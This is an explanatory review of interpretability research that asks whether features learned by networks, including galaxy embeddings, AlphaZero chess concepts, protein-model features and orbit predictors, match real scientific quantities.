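| Galaxy | True redshift | Embedding, first telescope | Embedding, second telescope | Prediction from the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Q | 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
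| R | 1.5 | 15 | 25 | 2.5 |

The distances between the galaxies are the same in both sets of embeddings, so neighbour overlap and CKA are both perfect. The predictions are also in the right order, but each is too high by 1, which gives an $R^2$ of −5. Subtracting 10 from the second set of embeddings would correct the predictions. With more dimensions, the second set could also be a rotated copy of the first, and the probe would then read a direction that has little to do with redshift.

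For this reason, the study's title claims somewhat more than the transfer test shows. Probes trained on either telescope's embeddings could predict redshift from that telescope's data, so both sets of embeddings contained the information, but the networks had no common direction and scale for it. That isn't very surprising, because the same galaxy has different colours in visible and infrared light, and nobody had trained these networks to ignore the difference. Duraphe and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter, a small step trained to convert one set of embeddings into the other, might make the probes work. They tested such a conversion between images and spectra, and it helped to match galaxies, but they didn't use it to predict a physical quantity.

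Another reason why similar neighbourhoods don't imply a shared physical variable is harder to correct. Two galaxies may be neighbours in both sets because they look equally large or have a bright star beside them, from which we can infer little about their redshift. When Duraphe and colleagues removed everything that a linear formula could predict from brightness, colour and redshift, 97% of the neighbour overlap remained. This fits the 7% drop that Borrell and colleagues found after removing their three directions. Most of the agreement in both studies seems to come from properties that neither study has identified.

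Neighbour overlap was also a poor guide to which layers were useful. Duraphe and colleagues chose one layer by how well it matched images of the same galaxy and another by how well a probe predicted a measured property. They did this for four properties, in both directions between telescopes. The layer chosen by matching did worse in all eight comparisons, with an $R^2$ lower by 0.060 to 3.62.

### The disagreement about model size

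Both studies find agreement about neighbours across telescopes, and that it can behave very differently from CKA. They differ on whether it increases with network size. Borrell and colleagues report that it usually does. After accounting for embedding length, survey and family, Duraphe and colleagues found no such increase in the strongest agreement at any layer. In the final layer, agreement was slightly weaker in larger networks, though this result was uncertain.

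The choice of layer probably explains some of this. Borrell and colleagues generally used one recommended layer per network, whereas Duraphe and colleagues searched every layer. A smaller network may agree just as well at a layer that the earlier study didn't examine. The later study also kept DINOv3 in its analysis. The count behind the earlier claim treated all 96 comparisons as independent, although many involved the same networks, so it is weaker evidence for an effect of size than 96 independent comparisons would be.

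The link between neighbour overlap and probe performance is better supported, because it remained when Borrell and colleagues controlled for size. It is also compatible with the failed transfers. A network can preserve a lot of information about redshift in each telescope's images, and so have good probe scores and high overlap, but encode that information differently for each telescope.

### Shared data and shared bias

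Networks could also agree because they share something besides the galaxies. The comparisons by Borrell and colleagues differ in how far they rule this out.

| Comparison | Galaxies | Separate networks? | Separate observations? | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring sizes from one family, Webb images | 1,670 | Yes, with similar design and training | No | 23–52% |
| DINOv3 and other families, Webb images | 1,670 | Yes | No | 16–23% |
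| One network, Subaru and Webb images | 1,670 | No | Yes | 7–16% |
| Image networks and Specformer | 18,600 | Yes | Yes | 0.5–1.4% |

When different networks receive the same images, an image flaw can make two galaxies neighbours in all of them. Using images from two telescopes removes most such flaws, but if the same network processes both sets, their agreement is little evidence that separate networks converge. Only the comparison with Specformer avoids both problems. Its overlap is well above the chance level of about 0.05%, so separate networks do find some of the same neighbours from images and spectra. The overlap is still by far the lowest in the table, partly because the sample is larger. A high overlap may also be impossible, because a spectrum doesn't record a galaxy's shape.

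Shared galaxy pictures in the training data probably do not explain the results, since probes also worked on several families of networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs without a galaxy category. Borrell and colleagues note that networks trained on material from the internet, such as CLIP, may have been trained on some galaxy pictures by accident. Training on the same everyday photographs could still give networks the same tendencies, such as responding strongly to colour or to edges at certain angles, and these would carry over to galaxies.

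Neither astronomy study reports a comparison with untrained networks, which also preserve some of the structure in their inputs. Shuffling the galaxies shows that the agreement depends on comparing embeddings of the same galaxy, but it can't show that training produced the agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that an embedding depends on both the network and the data it receives, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain why embeddings agree.

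Networks can also agree on a pattern that comes from how astronomers observe. In the COSMOS galaxies, higher redshift goes with higher stellar mass, mainly because astronomers can detect only the more luminous galaxies at great distances, and these are usually more massive. Borrell and colleagues found that the probe directions for mass and redshift were related in a similar way in all the networks, which they attribute to this selection effect. They trained the probes on catalogue values that already contained the correlation, so any embedding with enough information would probably have given a similar result. Anyone who took the networks' agreement as evidence about galaxies in general would wrongly conclude that distant galaxies are more massive.

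*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this problem, which is that unless something determines what an embedding represents, convergence could reflect a spurious correlation that many networks have learned. Huh and colleagues also mention a social cause of convergence. Researchers often try to build systems that behave like people, and designs that suit the available hardware tend to succeed. Both tendencies would make networks more alike without making them more accurate.

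### Which of three objects is the odd one out?

Networks can also be compared with people, who didn't learn to see by training on ImageNet. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million human judgements about pictures of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. For each judgement, a person looked at pictures of three objects and chose the one least like the others.

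The team gave the same task to VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet's categories. For any three pictures, they calculated the dot product of each pair of embeddings from the layer before the output, treated the pair with the highest value as the most similar, and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out. If the values were 8 for a dog and a cat, 3 for the dog and a car, and 2 for the cat and the car, the car would be the odd one out. They did this for 20 million sets of three, drawn from 24,102 pictures.

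They then looked for a short list of properties that would predict each set of choices. In this model, every object has a value of zero or more for each property, and most of its values are close to zero. The method found 68 properties for people and 70 for the network. The two lists did about equally well, each accounting for over 80% of the variation in how similar the pictures were, but their contents differed.

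Two experts judged whether each property was mainly about meaning, such as "food-related", mainly about appearance, such as "round" or "green", or a mixture. The human list consisted mainly of properties about meaning. Far more of the network's properties were about appearance or a mixture, and the experts found the same tendency in four other networks. A separate check that used a text model instead of the experts' ratings gave a similar pattern.

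When the team compared the human and network properties directly, the network's only approximated the human ones and were less consistent than their names implied. Many of the network's properties still looked convincing one at a time. When the team used an image generator to make pictures that scored as high as possible on a property, the pictures fitted the name people had given it. As with features from sparse autoencoders, a name that fitted the strongest examples was a poor guide to everything else the property covered.

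The result may depend partly on the use of dot products to obtain the network's choices. A dot product adds up contributions from every number in the embedding, so large values count the most, whether or not they matter to people. The embedding could contain the meaning-related properties as small values that have little effect on the choices. Mahner and colleagues show that VGG-16's similarities rely more on appearance than people's do, but not that the network lacks the properties people use.

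Closer agreement with people wouldn't show that a network had found natural kinds, either. People chose ImageNet's 1,000 categories and labelled its photographs, so a network trained on them has already learned from human judgements.

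## Checking learned features against independent measurements

To test whether a feature corresponds to something in the world, it is better to compare it with measurements from a different instrument or a laboratory experiment than to check whether it agrees with other networks or people. The comparison isn't conclusive, because those measurements can also be flawed.

### Predicting a galaxy's metals from its picture

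The chemical elements in a galaxy's gas emit light at particular wavelengths, which appear as bright lines in the galaxy's spectrum. Astronomers use these lines to estimate the gas's metallicity, meaning its share of elements heavier than helium. They usually express it through the ratio of oxygen to hydrogen atoms:

$$Z = 12 + \log_{10}(\mathrm{O/H}).$$

An ordinary colour picture doesn't separate the spectral lines. In *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, the astronomer John Wu nevertheless trained a network to predict metallicity from pictures. Wu used 117,223 galaxies with spectra from the Sloan survey and kept a fifth of them for testing.

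The design is an ordinary image network with one extra step. Just before the output, the network describes each picture with 512 numbers. The extra step keeps the four largest and sets the other 508 to zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the four that remain. As a smaller example, suppose there are six numbers and the step keeps two:

$$(0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.3,\ 0,\ 0.7,\ 0.2) \rightarrow (0,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.7,\ 0).$$

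If the weights for these two features are 0.5 and −0.4 and the constant is 8.7, the predicted metallicity is 8.7 + 0.45 − 0.28 = 8.87. The network selects features with the top-k rule that some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use. Because the rule is part of the network itself here, the predictions can depend only on the features the rule keeps.

The galaxies' metallicities had a spread of 0.207 dex, where 1 dex is a factor of ten. Two features were enough to predict them with a typical error of 0.087 dex, or about 22%, which accounts for about 82% of the variation. An ordinary network in an earlier study had an error of 0.085 dex. Wu also trained the network three times from scratch with only two features allowed per galaxy, and the error averaged 0.0858 dex. The accuracy is repeatable, but these runs don't show that the same two features appear each time.

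For comparison, Wu applied principal component analysis (PCA) to an ordinary network's embeddings. The first two components predicted metallicity with an error of 0.175 dex, and using the first eight lowered the error only to 0.092 dex. The ordinary network also computes its answer as a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, so a single direction in the embedding must predict metallicity well. PCA can miss that direction if the embeddings vary little along it. It therefore seems unlikely that the useful information is spread across those numbers in highly nonlinear ways, as Wu suggests it may be.

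Features learned from human concepts did much worse. The best weighted sum of the 512 numbers in a version of Zoobot trained on volunteers' answers about galaxy shape had an error of 0.183 dex, only slightly better than guessing the average for every galaxy.

### Fibres that collect only part of the light

One of the two main features responds to red galaxies with bright cores, either ellipticals or disks seen face-on, and is associated with high metallicity. The other responds to blue disks seen edge-on and is associated with low metallicity. But a galaxy's metallicity can't depend on the angle from which we see it.

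The likely explanation is how the Sloan survey collects spectra. It places an optical fibre on each galaxy, and the fibre may cover only the middle. The outskirts of a disk usually contain fewer metals than the centre. The fibre misses the outskirts of a face-on disk, but when the disk is edge-on, some of the outskirts lie in front of and behind the centre, so their light enters the fibre too. A galaxy with a metallicity of 9.0 in the centre and 8.6 in the outskirts might therefore measure 9.0 face-on and 8.8 edge-on. In 2004, Tremonti and others noticed that metal-poor galaxies in the survey were often steeply inclined disks, and attributed this to the fibres. Wu points out that the network has captured the same bias.

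The feature correctly predicts what the fibre will record, so it would pass a test on more Sloan galaxies. As a description of the metals in the whole galaxy, it is mistargeted, at least in how it responds to viewing angle. The network could learn this error from the labels because orientation is visible in the pictures. Zhao and Ting describe a general problem with using spectra to label a larger set of observations: the labels carry over the limits of the instrument, the selection of objects that have spectra, and the physical model used to interpret the spectra.

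Astronomers could test the explanation with instruments that take spectra across a whole galaxy. If edge-on and face-on disks of the same mass and colour had the same metallicity once all their light was included, the difference would have come from the fibres. This bias was already known, but researchers could easily mistake a similar, undescribed bias for a discovery about galaxies.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

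Metallicity is a familiar quantity, so the galaxy network couldn't show whether people can verify a concept they don't yet have. Chess is a good place to test this, because AlphaZero plays better than any person and may use ideas that human players lack, as in Boge's Actually Smart Hans problem. Earlier studies probed AlphaZero for known concepts, but *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for new ones.

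Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with others it rated lower. They looked for a direction $v$ in its embeddings that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the embedding of a position in the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ that of a position in a worse one. Among the directions that satisfied this, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, which makes most entries zero. The procedure uses no human labels.

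To decide which directions were worth showing to people, Schut and colleagues tested whether each one could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the direction. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate directions.

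They also tested for novelty by checking whether a direction was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play could still pass, because the test compares games rather than what people know.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved about four new puzzles for each of the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

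| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. Because the pawn has moved, White can later gain an advantage by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop; otherwise, White would be losing.

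Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

The main weakness is that the grandmaster study had no control group comparable to the students trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero, which would raise their scores even if they didn't understand a particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think grandmasters are less susceptible to it. Having a second group of grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions would have tested it.

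The scoring is also less independent than it seems, because it measures players' agreement with AlphaZero, much as accuracy on Galaxy Zoo measures agreement with volunteers. AlphaZero's moves are probably good, but having players finish the games against a strong opponent would show whether their new choices win more often.

### Protein features and missing database entries

Biologists can compare features with databases of known facts about proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. The version they studied has a 320-number embedding for each amino acid, and the SAE for each layer has 10,240 features.

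They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations, such as binding sites and domains (large sections of a protein with a recognisable structure). The score for each match was

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the feature's active positions that have the label, and the recall $R$ is the share of labelled regions that the feature finds. A feature only has to be active somewhere in a region to find it. For example, one feature was active at two amino acids in each of 45 domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. Counting every amino acid gave it a recall of 0.011, but counting domains gave it a perfect 1. This method suits features that are more specific than the labels, though a high score doesn't mean that a feature marks out the whole domain.

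Simon and Zou chose matches using 25,000 proteins and checked them on another 25,000. The table shows the number of matches that scored above 0.5 in both sets.

| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Most matches in any layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Single neurons | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features after shuffling ESM-2's weights | 0 | 0 |

The SAE had 32 times as many features as there were neurons, so it had more chances to match a label. But the SAE for the shuffled model had just as many features and matched none of the concepts, although hundreds of its features responded to particular types of amino acid. Matching features to biological labels therefore distinguished a trained network from a shuffled one, which description scores for language models often fail to do.

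A few apparent mistakes were gaps in the database. One feature was strongly active on a protein that had no label for the Nudix motif, a short pattern found in all the other proteins that strongly activated the feature. InterPro, another database, lists the motif in that protein. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for a domain called peptidase S1. InterPro's entries show only that the motif and the domain occur somewhere in these proteins, and InterPro also relies heavily on sequence patterns, so this is weaker evidence than a laboratory test. A third feature suggested that some bacterial enzymes have binding sites for a sugar compound and for magnesium, but nobody has yet validated those sites.

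Databases also have limited coverage. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the SAE's features, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 a standard collection of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries.

Physical measurements avoid this limitation. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* compares SAE features with the melting temperatures of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Features associated with high melting temperatures corresponded to bonds and amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies, and to some amino acids whose effects had not been characterised but which might also stabilise them.

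Features that agree extensively with a database may describe a cell's state accurately without capturing what caused it. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Many features matched known biology. But when a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, changed a cell's gene activity, the features reflected the overall change and not specifically which genes the factor controls.

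### Blood and speech as signs of brain disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how extracted features led to a possible blood test. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Pleiades, a network developed by Prima Mente that learned from human DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical marks attached to DNA. Prima Mente had used Pleiades' embeddings to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of them Alzheimer's patients.

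Goodfire's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments, which earlier research had not linked to the disease. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

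They then tested fragment length without the network, calculating seven simple measures of it, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measures for only 81 people, so some were bound to look useful by chance. To reduce this risk, they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the data, kept the 11 measures chosen at least 90% of the time, and combined them in a simple formula. The table shows how well this formula and others worked on 25 people from a separate study. The score is the chance that a random patient gets a higher value than a random person without the disease, so guessing would score 0.5.

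| Measures used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably predicts better than guessing, but with data from 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to show that it predicts better than methylation. The final formula scored 0.51 on Parkinson's data. This suggests that it doesn't respond to brain disease in general, although technical differences between the datasets could also explain the low score. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease.

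Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, compared a learned feature with brain scans. Their network detected Parkinson's disease from recordings of people describing a picture, drawn from a group of 208 patients and 52 healthy people. The SAE features correlated most strongly with spectral flux, a measure of how much the mix of frequencies changes from moment to moment. Spectral flux tends to be lower in patients, whose speech is flatter. It was also related to the size of the putamen, a brain region involved in movement, measured in MRI scans that the network never received.

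Spectral flux is harder to separate from the network than fragment length is. Plantinga and colleagues found that standard speech measures, including flux, didn't predict the disease well on their own. Their version of flux gives more weight to the moments the network attends to, which are mostly quiet. Part of the measure's usefulness may therefore come from which moments the network attends to, and nobody has yet written a formula for selecting them.

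### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In these cases researchers had a useful feature and wanted to know what it corresponded to. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a known physical law and tests whether a network has learned it from its effects.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its $R^2$ on new solar systems was above 0.9999. The force on each planet follows Newton's law of gravitation,

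$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network had organised what it learned around masses and distances, it should have needed only a few examples to predict forces.

Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. As a control, they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the procedure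 recovered Newton's law for every sample. The failure therefore came from what the network had learned rather than from the search program.

Vafa and colleagues studied networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks nearly always made legal moves, but often got the board wrong when asked to reconstruct it. The incorrect boards frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. Training had rewarded the networks only for predicting moves, which didn't require distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. For the same reason, a network trained on Galaxy Zoo votes could treat two physically different galaxies alike if volunteers would give both the same answers.

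In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit result to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting embedding, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. After training, a linear probe recovered positions from these embeddings with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't calculate distances accurately.

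Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the inputs during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ of linear probes for two sets of quantities.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

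With a long history, the network encoded the ellipse that the planet follows, as in Kepler's description of orbits. With two positions, it encoded the force. This makes sense because over a short time $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $r_t$ is now the planet's position at time $t$ and $a_t$ is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The network already has the two positions, so the acceleration is the only part it has to work out.

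This supports Kieval's argument that building theory into a network can make it more likely to learn real structure. Liu and colleagues supplied the assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past. However, they tested for force with probes, whereas the earlier study tested how the network handled a new task. Their result shows that force can be read from the two-position network, but not that this network would pass the earlier test.

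The networks with long histories also made better predictions further into the future, so someone who judged the networks by accuracy would have chosen the ones that encoded force less well. Those networks had still learned a real property of the orbit, the shape of its ellipse, though that shape doesn't explain why the planet follows it.

### From a candidate feature to a scientific concept

Turning a direction in a network into a concept that scientists use takes several steps, though not always in the same order. Researchers first need to know that the feature itself, not just the network's accuracy, reappears after retraining.

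Next, other people need to be able to identify the feature without the network. Fragment length met this requirement immediately because laboratories already measure it. Only its connection with Alzheimer's disease was new. The chess ideas don't yet meet the requirement. Schut and colleagues describe one as a way of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit a great deal of ordinary chess, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear what the idea's examples have in common. Players may be able to learn from examples alone, but without a better description it is hard to tell whether two of them have learned the same idea.

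The description then has to predict new cases, with every threshold and formula fixed in advance. Goodfire says tests in larger groups of people are under way. Even if the description passes, researchers will still have to rule out measurement errors. For fragment length, they could split blood from one person into several samples, store and process them differently, and check whether the result changes.

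Where possible, researchers should also intervene on the objects that the data describe, as Buckner proposes. For the nanobodies, biologists could replace one of the candidate amino acids and measure whether the melting temperature falls. Intervening on a network's features shows what they do in the network, but it is not evidence about real proteins. For example, Simon and Zou worked with features that respond to glycine, an amino acid, when it occurs at every third position. Raising the value of these features at one position made ESM-2 more likely to predict another glycine three places later, while raising features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised.

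Scientists sometimes accept a concept before they can explain it. Astronomers used Kepler's ellipses for decades before Newton explained them, and Hubble's classes became standard because they were useful for describing galaxies. Newton's concept of force was more widely useful because the same law applies to tides and falling objects as well as orbits. Astronomers would have little reason to make a new galaxy feature a standard category if it predicted metallicity in only one survey, but they would have good reason if they could also measure it in another telescope's images and use it to predict the galaxies' ages or gas content.
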